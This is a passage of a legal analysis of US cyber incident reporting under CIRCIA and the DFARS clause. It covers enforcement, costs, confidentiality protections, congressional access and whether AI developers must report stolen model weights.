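CISA enforces the duty in stages, starting with a request for information. The agency's director may send one if there is reason to believe that a covered entity failed to report an incident or ransom payment. The evidence can come from news coverage, CISA's own analysis or other information the government holds. The request, which the company cannot appeal, must summarize that evidence, describe the information CISA wants and set a date for the reply.

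If the company doesn't reply by that date, or its answer is inadequate, the director may issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The director must wait at least 72 hours after the request and cannot delegate the decision. Under the proposal, a company has seven calendar days to ask the director to withdraw the subpoena.

If the company still refuses, the director may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue the company in federal district court. The court can order the company to comply and punish further refusal as contempt.

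A company keeps more control over its information if it cooperates before CISA issues a subpoena. Its answers to a request for information receive the same legal protections as a timely report, but material that CISA obtains by subpoena does not. CISA's director may give subpoenaed material to prosecutors or regulators if it suggests grounds for a criminal case or enforcement action.

The statute sets no fine for failing to report, but government contractors that don't report could be suspended or debarred, which means barred from federal contracts. Under the proposal, the director must refer any case that may justify either penalty to the Homeland Security official who can impose it. The director may also alert the officials who manage a company's existing contracts. Knowingly making a false statement in a report is a federal crime.

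Emil Sayegh, chief executive of the compliance company CyberSheath, told Poireault that CIRCIA would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". That may be true for attacks that people notice. A ransomware attack that closes a hospital will reach the news, and CISA can then ask why it received no report. Enforcement will probably be much weaker for a quiet data theft that interrupts nothing, because CISA needs reason to suspect an incident before it can send even the first request.

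### Costs and objections

CISA estimated in 2024 that the rule would cover 316,244 entities, which would submit 210,525 reports through 2033. That is less than one report per entity, so many would file none in that period. CISA put the total cost at $2.6 billion. Industry would bear $1.4 billion of that, or roughly $4,400 per entity, and would spend more on reading and understanding the rule than on preserving records or writing reports.

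After receiving hundreds of comments on the proposal, CISA held town halls in June 2026. Fein and colleagues report that many participants wanted CISA to drop the size test. A company's size does not directly measure any of the factors that Congress told CISA to consider, although an attack on a large company is likely to affect more people. Without the size test, the rule would cover fewer companies whose failure would matter little to the public, but CISA would need sector-based criteria that catch all the important ones.

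Participants also warned that the broad definition of an incident would bring CISA too many reports of little value. In the 2024 proposal, CISA had argued that the statutory minimum was already high enough to exclude routine incidents. It had also rejected a suggestion to count only attacks on critical systems, partly because companies would then have to decide in advance which of their systems were critical. The Colonial Pipeline attack supports CISA's position. The attackers hit the company's business network, not the pipeline's controls, but the company still shut down the pipeline.

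Some participants also feared that collecting details of many companies' networks, defenses and unrepaired weaknesses in one place would create a security risk. CISA acknowledged the concern and invited suggestions for asking fewer questions. Others complained about how much they would have to report within 72 hours. CISA replied that companies with limited information could add the rest in supplemental reports.

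Companies from several sectors also asked CISA to make more use of the exception for similar reports. According to the proposal, more than three dozen federal cyber reporting requirements were already in effect. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to relaxing its test for similarity. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

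CISA made no firm commitments at the town halls. Its officials repeatedly asked critics for exact wording and objective criteria, which Fein and colleagues take as a sign that CISA was considering targeted clarifications. They expect the requirements to stay largely the same. They also note that the final rule may not settle whether CIRCIA applies to foreign companies or to infrastructure outside the United States.

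### The path to White House review

The statute gave CISA 18 months from its proposal to issue a final rule, which set a deadline of October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and a later target of May 2026, and its current target is September 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to scheduling problems during a Department of Homeland Security shutdown. CISA announced the town halls in February but did not hold them until June.

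The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that examines major rules before agencies publish them, began its review on 1 October and can take up to 90 days, or until about the end of December. Companies can ask to meet White House officials during the review. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* advised those with unresolved concerns to act quickly because many reviews take only a few weeks, though this one had already lasted almost six weeks by 10 November.

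Publication will not necessarily start the reporting duties at once. Under the statute, they begin on the dates that the final rule sets.

### What companies can report voluntarily now

Until those dates, companies can decide for themselves whether to report incidents and ransom payments to CISA.

Companies can report voluntarily with a form that CISA updated on 9 November 2026. The new version has companies say whether an incident involved malicious software, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider, Mascellino reports. It describes the intruder's actions using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods. CISA hopes that more consistent answers will help it recognize when incidents that seem separate are part of one campaign. It has not said whether companies will use the same form under CIRCIA.

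CIRCIA also extends its legal protections to voluntary reports. The statute delays the mandatory duties until the final rule takes effect but does not delay the section on voluntary reporting, so the protections for voluntary reports may already apply. CISA, however, points companies to the older program for protecting critical infrastructure information. A company that wants certainty could ask CISA which protections will apply before sending anything sensitive.

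Voluntary reporting will continue after the rule takes effect. Organizations that are not covered entities will be able to report any incident, and covered entities will be able to report incidents that are not substantial.

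## How well are the reports shielded from the public, courts and regulators?

CIRCIA shields a breach report from FOIA requests, from use in court and from most use by regulators. The DFARS clause mainly limits whom the Defense Department may share a report with, and gives contractors weaker protection from FOIA and little in court. Congress wrote CIRCIA's protections into the statute, so CISA's final rule can add detail but not remove them. A company loses most of these protections if it supplies information only after CISA issues a subpoena.

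| | CIRCIA report, or answer to CISA's request for information | Answer to a CIRCIA subpoena | DFARS report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA | Exemption 3 | Possibly Exemption 4 | Mainly Exemption 4 |
| State open-records laws | CIRCIA overrides them | No clear override | No override |
| Lawyer-client privilege | Sharing does not waive it | Ordinary rules apply | Ordinary rules apply |
| Evidence in court | Courts may not admit it | No clear ban | No ban |
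| Regulators | May not use it against the company, with exceptions | May use it if CISA's director passes it on | No ban, but the report alone does not prove poor security |
| Lawsuits over the act of reporting | Courts must dismiss them | No clear protection | Courts must dismiss them if the company is cleared or designated as critical |

### Public requests for CIRCIA reports

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* exempts the whole report from FOIA, so CISA does not have to release even the harmless parts. The exemption also overrides state, local and tribal disclosure laws, so a state agency that receives a copy can refuse to release it, and a public board does not have to reveal it at an open meeting.

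The exemption applies to "reports", so it may not cover documents that CISA writes itself. If an analyst summarizes a company's report in an internal memo, a requester could argue that the memo is not exempt because the company did not submit it. CISA would probably reply that it can at least withhold the passages that repeat the company's information. A company can give CISA a second ground for refusal, under Exemption 4, by designating its report as commercial, financial and proprietary information.

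CIRCIA also exempts reports from rules on ex parte communications, which are private contacts with an official who is deciding a case or writing a regulation. Without this exemption, an agency might have to put a company's report in the public file of a proceeding involving the company.

### Lawsuits, evidence and privilege

Nobody can sue a company solely for submitting a CIRCIA report that follows the rule. If a hospital tells CISA that an intruder got in through a flaw in a vendor's software, the vendor cannot sue the hospital for reporting it. Patients can still sue the hospital for careless security.

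The patients could not obtain the report through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side demands documents from the other. The ban also covers drafts and other records, but only if the hospital created them solely for reporting.

Many records of a breach serve several purposes. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Customers who sued the bank asked for Mandiant's report, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, finding that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without the litigation. The case concerned a different protection, for material prepared for litigation, but a court could reason the same way about an investigator's report that a company used both to brief its board and to fill in CISA's form. To be safe, a company would have to keep its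 drafts for CISA separate from the rest of its investigation.

Even then, the ban protects only the documents, not the facts in them. A plaintiff who cannot read the report can still question an engineer under oath about when the intruder copied the files. A journalist can interview former employees or find the stolen data for sale online.

The ban also covers criminal trials. Prosecutors may use a report to investigate the intruder, but they would have to prove their case with other evidence, such as the company's original logs.

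Companies often investigate breaches through their lawyers so that the findings are privileged, meaning opponents in court cannot demand them. A company that volunteers a privileged document to the government normally loses the privilege against everyone else, and most federal appeals courts have refused to make an exception. CIRCIA makes one, so a company can include its lawyers' findings in a report without exposing them to plaintiffs. The DFARS clause has no such exception, so a contractor that volunteers its lawyers' analysis to the Defense Department may later have to give it to people who sue.

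### What regulators and other agencies may do with a report

Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not use information they obtained "solely" through a company's report to CISA to regulate that company, including through an enforcement action. A regulator that learns of the same breach from a customer's complaint or its own inspection can still act on that information. CIRCIA also leaves intact regulators' own powers to demand information from the company.

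The ban has an exception for any regulator that expressly lets companies meet its reporting requirements by filing with CISA. Companies have long asked to file a single report for several agencies, but under this exception a regulator that agrees may also use the report against them.

Reports may also inform new regulations on the security of information systems. If many companies reported similar thefts, a regulator that already had the authority could respond with a security rule that bound all of them.

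The ban protects only the company that suffered the incident or paid the ransom. It does not mention suppliers, so a cloud provider whose mistakes appear in a customer's report has less protection than the customer. Federal agencies, however, may use any report only for the following purposes:

- a cybersecurity purpose, or identifying a cyber threat or a security vulnerability
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism
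- responding to a serious threat to a child
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting a crime that arises from the reported incident, or one of the crimes listed in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

An agency therefore could not use a breach report to check a company's taxes or review its planned merger. The crimes listed in the 2015 act include fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets, so the FBI could use a report about a stolen design to investigate an unrelated case of economic espionage.

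The 2015 act is temporary. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators wanted Congress to renew it for ten more years. A lapse would probably not remove the listed crimes from CIRCIA, because courts usually read a law's reference to a specific provision as adopting the provision's text at the time the law passed.

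### What a company loses by waiting for a subpoena

A company that missed its 72-hour deadline can still get CIRCIA's protections by fully answering CISA's first request for information. Under the U.S. Code, those protections do not cover answers that CISA has to compel.

A company that answers a subpoena most clearly loses protection from regulators, who may use the answer against it if CISA's director passes it on. The director can do this without consulting the company and needs to find only that the facts "may constitute grounds" for a case, which is a low standard.

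The company probably also loses the FOIA exemption and the ban on use in court for what it provides under subpoena. CISA's 2024 proposal describes its section on protections as covering reports, the information in them and responses to requests for information, without mentioning subpoenas. If someone requested a subpoena answer under FOIA, CISA could still withhold it under Exemption 4, or under the exemption for law enforcement records if release would interfere with an investigation. The company would have to protect privileged documents in the ordinary way, by objecting before it handed them over.

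### Whom the Defense Department may show a report

The DFARS clause protects "contractor attributional/proprietary information". This covers information that identifies the contractor, even indirectly, such as through a plant's location, as well as personal information, trade secrets and commercial information that the company does not customarily share. The Defense Department must guard this information against unauthorized release and, in authorized releases, try to include only what the recipient needs. The contractor must mark the information as far as practicable.

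The clause authorizes the department to release a contractor's information to the following recipients outside the department:

- organizations whose missions the information may affect
- organizations that may help to diagnose, detect or mitigate cyber incidents
- government bodies that conduct counterintelligence or law enforcement investigations
- recipients who need it for national security purposes, including other defense companies in an information-sharing program
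- support contractors that help the government with this work

These limits apply fully only to information that was not created by or for the department, such as the contractor's own business files on a server it hands over for analysis. The clause treats the incident report itself as created by or for the department, so the department may also release it for "any other lawful Government purpose."

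That phrase is hard to reconcile with the statutes underlying the clause. Sections 391 and 393 of Title 10 allow the department to share what it learns through their reporting procedures with only four groups of recipients, which roughly match the first four in the clause. Neither section has a catch-all for other government purposes. The clause makes its wider permission subject to "all applicable statutory" restrictions, so the narrower list probably prevails for cleared contractors and designated transport companies. Other contractors can rely only on the clause.

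The original version of section 393, passed in January 2013, barred the department from sharing a contractor's own information outside the department without the contractor's approval. Congress replaced that rule with the current list of recipients in November 2015, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The change let the department warn other targets without the victim's consent.

A separate clause, 252.204-7009, binds the support contractors, who may compete with the reporting company. It restricts what they may do with the information and lets that company sue them for damages if they misuse it.

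### Lawsuits against defense contractors

Sections 391 and 393 protect some contractors from lawsuits unless the plaintiff proves that the contractor's willful misconduct caused the plaintiff's injury. The proof must be by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. FindLaw's text of section 391 names the DFARS clause, so a designated transport company is protected when it follows the clause. Section 393 protects cleared contractors. A small supplier with neither status must also report under the clause but has no such protection.

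The defense regime also lacks CIRCIA's bans on the use of reports in court and by regulators. Under a Defense Department rule, the department's own officials may not treat a report by itself as evidence of inadequate security, but they may still weigh the incident alongside other evidence.

Contractors have reason to worry that the government could use their breach reports as leads in False Claims Act cases, which the DFARS clause would not prevent. Under the act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that lied to get paid, and the Justice Department has applied it to contractors that overstated their cybersecurity. In March 2025, the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's case alleging that it had not met the security requirements in its Army and Air Force contracts.

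### Are DFARS reports exempt from FOIA?

The Defense Department probably cannot use sections 391 and 393 to withhold a breach report under Exemption 3. A law passed after October 2009 qualifies only if it cites Exemption 3. Congress passed the first version of section 393 in January 2013 and section 391 in December 2014, and neither mentions FOIA.

The strongest counterargument is that both sections order the department to limit who receives the information. That resembles a withholding rule, and a court might have accepted it in an older law. But the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 3 quotes a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that a statute must "specifically exempt matters from disclosure". An order to provide "reasonable protection" for trade secrets is vaguer than that, and neither provision makes up for the missing citation.

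Congress had already cited Exemption 3 by number in an earlier law. In December 2011, about a year before it passed the first of the two reporting laws, it added section 130e to Title 10. That section, the U.S. Code's *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain critical infrastructure security information* (2018), allows the Secretary of Defense to exempt such information from disclosure under Exemption 3.

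Section 130e would cover few breach reports. It applies to information about weaknesses in infrastructure that the department owns or that others operate for it, such as a base's power supply. The Secretary must also determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy. Under the current U.S. Code, anyone may ask to see that determination and its basis.

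An older law, section 130 of Title 10, offers more protection. Passed in 1983, it lets the department withhold technical data with military or space uses if exporting the data would require a license. The D.C. Circuit accepted it as an Exemption 3 statute in 2012, and it predates the citation rule. If a contractor's report includes part of a controlled missile drawing, the department can withhold the drawing under section 130, but it would need another exemption to withhold the description of the break-in.

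### How far Exemption 4 protects a contractor

The Defense Department has a good case under Argus Leader for withholding most of a DFARS report under Exemption 4. Companies customarily keep the details of their networks and security failures private. In the DFARS clause, the government also promises to guard against unauthorized release. This assures contractors of privacy, although the Supreme Court left open whether such an assurance is necessary. The case is weaker if the contractor has already made the same details public.

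A requester could first argue that some of the report isn't commercial information. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit considered a request for the names of companies connected with the supply of a drug for federal executions. It held that the names weren't commercial just because releasing them might harm the companies' business. By that reasoning, a contractor's name and the bare fact that someone broke into its network might not count as commercial, while a description of its products or network design more likely would.

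The requester could also argue that Exemption 4 doesn't cover the report, because the exemption applies only to information obtained from outside the government and the DFARS clause treats the report as "created by or for" the Defense Department. This argument is probably weak, because the contractor still supplied the facts and another part of the clause describes the contractor's submissions as information "obtained from the contractor". The argument is stronger for a damage assessment that department officials wrote themselves, at least for their own conclusions about the harm to military programs. The department could classify those conclusions if their release would damage national security.

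Under a 1987 executive order, an agency must normally notify a contractor and give it a chance to object before releasing information that may be commercially confidential. If the agency rejects the objections, the contractor can ask a court to block the release, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Chrysler v. Brown (1979). The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets and similar business information without legal authority, so officials cannot simply choose to release material that Exemption 4 protects.

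A contractor covered by both regimes may file two reports about the same break-in with different FOIA protections. CIRCIA exempts the report submitted to CISA from FOIA disclosure. The Defense Department's copy of the DFARS report remains a Defense Department record, so a requester would have a better chance of obtaining that one.

### Who in government sees a CIRCIA report

CISA must make each report available to other federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. Under the U.S. Code, these include the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector, such as the Department of Energy for power companies. The President decides which others should receive reports and may set a specific time for sharing. The 24-hour deadline also applies to voluntary reports and to what CISA obtains through requests for information and subpoenas.

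A company that reports to CISA should therefore expect its sector's lead agency to know about the incident by the next day. In some sectors, that agency also regulates companies or works closely with agencies that do. CIRCIA's limits on how reports can be used reduce the risk to the company, but officials who have read a report will probably remember where to look if they later investigate.

Once the final rule takes effect, other agencies will also send reports to CISA. No agency can withhold a report by citing another law against disclosure within the executive branch. If the agency that first received a report promised stricter protection than CIRCIA provides, the U.S. Code requires CISA to honor that promise.

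Infrastructure companies and the public get less information, because CISA must first remove the victim's identity. State and local governments are among those due to receive anonymized reports about attack campaigns and trends. Anonymity may offer little protection in a field with only a handful of companies, because a few technical details could identify the victim.

Legal limits on sharing also don't prevent theft. CIRCIA requires CISA to store reports under at least the government's "moderate impact" security standard, which is meant for systems whose compromise would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. In January 2024 an intruder got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the data, but it warned the plants that someone might have seen it.

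### What CISA must publish

CISA must publish a quarterly report of aggregated, anonymized findings and recommendations drawn from companies' incident reports. Readers might learn, for example, that thefts through stolen employee passwords had doubled, but not which companies had suffered them. CISA must also review any "significant" incident, or group of related incidents that together count as significant, and distribute advice on preventing similar attacks.

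A separate annual report will show how often CISA had to request information from companies or subpoena them. The public version must include at least these numbers, with any victims anonymized. Outsiders could compare them with the number of incident reports to get a rough idea of compliance, but only for incidents that CISA suspected.

CISA must also look for ways to let academics and private researchers use its incident data, within the limits on disclosure. Neither the DFARS clause nor the statutes it implements require the Defense Department to publish anything comparable. So the public could learn about trends in CIRCIA reports every three months but hear nothing about thefts from defense contractors.

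### What Congress can obtain

CISA must begin briefing Congress within 60 days after the final rule takes effect, and then on the first day of each month. The briefings go to the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the two committees that oversee homeland security. Each briefing must give the number of required and voluntary reports, describe trends in attacks and summarize how the government has used the reports. It must also identify gaps in intelligence that have made incidents harder to counter. CISA does not have to name victims or hand over any company's report.

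A congressional committee could ask for a particular report. CISA could not use FOIA's exemptions to refuse, because the act expressly does not authorize withholding information from Congress. CISA could instead cite CIRCIA's list of permitted uses, which does not include congressional oversight.

The committee could reasonably answer that courts have been reluctant to read confidentiality laws as binding Congress unless the laws say so clearly. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential data on gas reserves, even though a statute barred the agency from making trade secrets public. No court has yet applied this reasoning to CIRCIA, whose limits on use are more detailed.

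Congress can also ask the company directly for its report. CIRCIA bans the use of the report in any "hearing" before an "authority of the United States", but this ban probably doesn't cover congressional committees. The federal wiretap law contains a very similar ban but adds "legislative committee" to its list, which suggests that Congress names its own committees when it means to include them. Like a plaintiff, a committee that couldn't get the report could still demand the underlying records and call the company's executives to testify.

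### The November 2026 order on federal contractors

An executive order now complicates any such request to a federal contractor. President Trump issued the order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (The White House, 2026), on 20 November, shortly before Democrats were due to take control in January. Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) quotes the order as accusing congressional leaders of seeking confidential executive branch information and harassing contractors.

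An order requires contractors to immediately tell the White House and the agency they work for about any current or future congressional request concerning their executive branch work or communications, according to Inquisitr. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) adds that contractors must follow instructions to withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, and that prime contractors must make sure their subcontractors comply. If a company disobeys, its agency must consider ending its contracts or barring it from new ones. The order does not change FOIA or restrict what a contractor may tell the public.

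A DFARS report seems to fall within the order, because it concerns a contractor's work for the Defense Department and is a communication with the executive branch. The clause also describes the report as information created by or for the department, which would help the administration claim control over it. The report may still not be privileged, because executive privilege mainly protects officials' advice and deliberations, and a contractor's account of how an intruder got into its server is neither.

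The order's effect on CIRCIA reports is less clear. The order does not cover companies with no federal contracts. When a contractor reports a breach of its purely commercial systems, the report is not part of its federal work, but the administration could argue that a report to CISA is still a communication with the executive branch.

An executive order cannot excuse a company from a valid congressional subpoena. In *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, Tillipman (2026) argues that contractors must now choose between an immediate threat to their business's survival and contempt proceedings later. Contempt of Congress is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to charge a company for obeying the President. A later administration could still bring charges, or Congress could sue.

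A similar conflict arose in 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule for either side and pushed Congress and the executive branch to negotiate, and they eventually settled. A dispute over a contractor's breach report could proceed similarly, with the company waiting for others to decide what it may hand over.

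### Protection for voluntary reports

CIRCIA's protections for voluntary reports also cover extra information that a company adds to a required report, so the company can describe a suspicion or an earlier failed attack without giving up confidentiality. The protections do not cover a report made only to another body, such as a call to the company's local FBI office.

The older route is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which Congress created in 2002. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* exempts information about the security of critical infrastructure from FOIA when a company submits it voluntarily, and also exempts the company's identity. The company must attach an express statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection. If it reports by phone, it must send the statement in writing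 soon afterwards. A company that forgets the statement in the rush after a breach may lose the protection.

The 2002 law also preserves privilege. If a company submits information in good faith, neither the government nor anyone else may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. As with CIRCIA, people can still obtain and use the same facts from another source.

Under the 2002 law, an official who knowingly discloses protected information without authorization can face a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office, according to PolicyRisk's summary. CIRCIA's section on protections sets no such penalty, though the Trade Secrets Act may apply to a leaked report. The 2002 law also expressly allows disclosure to Congress and its committees. CIRCIA has no such provision, which gives a company a better argument for keeping a report from Congress.

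The older program cannot replace CIRCIA for companies that will have to report, because it covers only information the government has not used its legal powers to compel. Once the final rule takes effect, a covered entity could still use the older program to report a weakness nobody has exploited, but it would have to rely on CIRCIA's protections for its reports of substantial cyber incidents.

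## Would an AI developer have to report stolen weights under either regime?

A large AI developer would probably have to report stolen weights to CISA once CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, if that rule resembles the 2024 proposal. The developer would have to report the theft to the Defense Department only if it affected a system that holds covered defense information and the developer's agreement with the department requires it to report such incidents. Until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, a developer that loses purely commercial weights probably does not have to report the theft to either agency.

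### Which developers work for the Defense Department

In July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to combat.

Legally, these awards appear to be other transaction agreements, which are Defense Department agreements outside ordinary procurement rules. DFARS clauses do not automatically apply to such agreements. Anthropic described its own award this way, and HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists OpenAI's as one. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* describes all four awards the same way. People often call the awards contracts, as Kelly (2025) did for Google in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*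 and Mathews (2025) did for xAI in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*.

The department has extended OpenAI's agreement to June 2027, according to HigherGov. OpenAI also had a smaller agreement of the same type with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations force. HigherGov values it at up to $3.5 million and lists its end date as October 2026.

In May 2026 the department announced another round of agreements, this time to put AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. Developers also supply models for everyday office use. In August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal, according to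 Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

If a prototype succeeds, the department can buy the finished product through an ordinary contract. That contract would normally contain the DFARS clause, unless it covered only unmodified off-the-shelf products. A standard ChatGPT subscription resembles an off-the-shelf product but may not qualify as one, because federal purchasing rules define off-the-shelf products as items of supply, which fits a program installed on a computer better than a model used over the internet.

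### Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation

Anthropic lost its defense work after a dispute over how the military could use its model, Claude. It sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reported that the Defense Department and the rest of the federal government had apparently canceled their contracts with Anthropic.

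The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude the company from certain purchases on security grounds. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the department's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

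The department did not stop using Claude at once. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were speeding up the move to other companies' models.

A developer without a defense agreement has no duty under the DFARS clause, unless it is a subcontractor whose agreement contains the clause. It is less clear whether a former contractor must report if it still has covered defense information on its servers. The department could argue that the duty lasts as long as the company holds the data, and the company could reply that the duty ended with the contract. The clause doesn't settle this, so both sides would have to look at the rest of the agreement and the terms on which it ended.

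The designation would not affect a developer's duties under CIRCIA, which do not depend on a defense agreement.

### Do the defense agreements require breach reports?

A Defense Department regulation also requires the reporting duty to appear in other transaction agreements that involve either operationally critical support or covered defense information on a contractor's unclassified systems. *Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, names these agreements alongside contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The duty in each must be identical to the regulation's, which closely matches the DFARS clause and has the same 72-hour deadline.

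The department can meet this requirement by referring to the regulation or by writing the duty out in full. In one example of the second method, terms reproduced by CapEdge, a contracting database, repeat the DFARS definition of covered defense information almost word for word, but replace "contractor" with "recipient" and "contract" with "agreement".

The regulation and the clause differ slightly in how a company files a report. The regulation requires an account on the department's procurement website, while the clause still requires a medium assurance certificate. The regulation also lets a company authorize its outside security firm to file. An AI developer should therefore check before a breach which version its agreement uses.

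Outsiders cannot easily tell what the four 2025 agreements require. The Intercept, a news organization, sued under FOIA and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of data between the company and the department. This exchange makes covered defense information more likely to reach a developer's own systems, and its presence there makes the reporting duty necessary.

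Even the released text may not be final. One document, an amended version of OpenAI's agreement, included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected this language. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It could be equally unclear whether a reporting term in the released documents is final.

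The department might also have left the duty out of an agreement by mistake. The regulation requires contractors to report, but it does this by requiring their agreements to include the duty, so a developer could argue that it never accepted the duty. Since G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States (1963), courts have sometimes read a missing mandatory clause into a government contract. That doctrine developed for ordinary procurement contracts, and it is unclear whether a court would apply it to an other transaction agreement. Under the regulation, an agreement's terms also prevail over inconsistent parts of the regulation if the department had authority to include those terms.

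### Would a developer be a covered entity under CIRCIA?

Under the 2024 proposal, every leading US AI developer would almost certainly be a covered entity. A covered entity must first belong to a critical infrastructure sector. The information technology sector already includes companies that provide software and computing services, so a developer would meet that requirement even without the separate AI sector that some people have proposed.

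Size alone would then be enough to cover the largest developers. The Small Business Administration's limits for most software businesses are tens of millions of dollars in average annual revenue, and leading AI developers take in billions. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be covered whether or not they developed AI.

Many developers would also qualify by providing information technology to the federal government. The General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the government, offered them ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a new agreement under which agencies pay no license fee and get half off the price of usage. A free license would probably still count, because the criterion covers companies that knowingly "provide" technology, even without a sale. OpenAI almost certainly does so knowingly, since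 the agreement is specifically for federal agencies.

This criterion matters most for smaller companies. For example, Reflection, a startup, is one of the eight companies with an agreement for classified networks. Even if its revenue fell below the small-business limit, supplying its models to the department would make it a covered entity.

It is less clear whether AI models count as security-sensitive software. A chatbot that only answers questions does not obviously have any of the listed attributes. A coding agent that runs commands on a customer's computer may have "direct or privileged access" to computing resources, especially if the customer gives it administrator permissions. A developer could argue that the permissions belong to the customer's account, not the model. The question is easier if the developer also makes a web browser, as Google does, because NIST lists browsers among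 its examples of critical software.

Because one criterion is enough, this uncertainty affects only small developers without federal customers. A lab with a few dozen researchers, billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could hold weights that a foreign government would want, but it might still count as a small business, depending on its main industry and whether an investor controls it. Neither the size test nor the information technology criteria depend on how valuable a company's weights are.

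### When does unusual traffic start the clock?

A company whose weights are stolen may at first see only an unusual amount of data leaving its network. The traffic could be a theft, a backup, or an engineer moving files to a new data center, and encryption may hide the contents. The two regimes use different tests for when the 72-hour reporting period begins, and neither has a specific rule for this situation.

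The DFARS clause does not define "discovery", and a violation of security policy can count as a compromise without proof that anyone copied files. But an automated alert alone does not show that anyone violated a policy. The best reading is probably that discovery happens once the contractor has evidence of a violation and cannot rule out copying, though a cautious contractor would count the reporting deadline from the alert.

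CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period begins when the company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. In the 2024 proposal, CISA accepted that a company may need some preliminary analysis first, but expected this to take hours, not days. It also expected technical specialists, rather than senior executives, to make the judgment. A developer therefore could not delay the deadline by waiting for its board or lawyers to agree that a theft had happened.

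The CIRCIA test still leaves a company more room not to report than the DFARS clause does, because it requires that harm has actually occurred. A company that sees unexplained traffic may not know whether it has been harmed.

| What the company knows | DFARS clause, where it applies | CIRCIA, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual amount of data left the network | Unsettled; counting from the alert is safest | Probably not yet, but the company should investigate within hours |
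| The data left through an account that an intruder controlled | The 72 hours have begun | The 72 hours have probably begun |
| The amount closely matches the weights and went to an unknown server | The 72 hours have begun | The 72 hours have begun, unless there is a good innocent explanation |

The size of a transfer can be strong evidence of theft. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. If slightly more than a terabyte went overnight from the server holding the weights to an unfamiliar address, engineers would have good reason to suspect that someone had copied the model.

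An intruder can make this harder to notice by sending the data slowly. At 100 megabits per second, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer. At 5 megabits per second, it takes more than 18 days, and each day's traffic may look ordinary. Some developers limit how fast data can leave the systems that store their weights, and Anthropic announced such controls in May 2025. These limits give a company more time to notice a theft, but they do not reveal what an encrypted transfer contained.

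A company that finds an intruder in its system may not need to determine whether the weights were copied, because it would typically have to report persistent unauthorized access to CISA anyway. The hardest case is therefore unusual traffic with no sign of who caused it.

### Four thefts under both regimes

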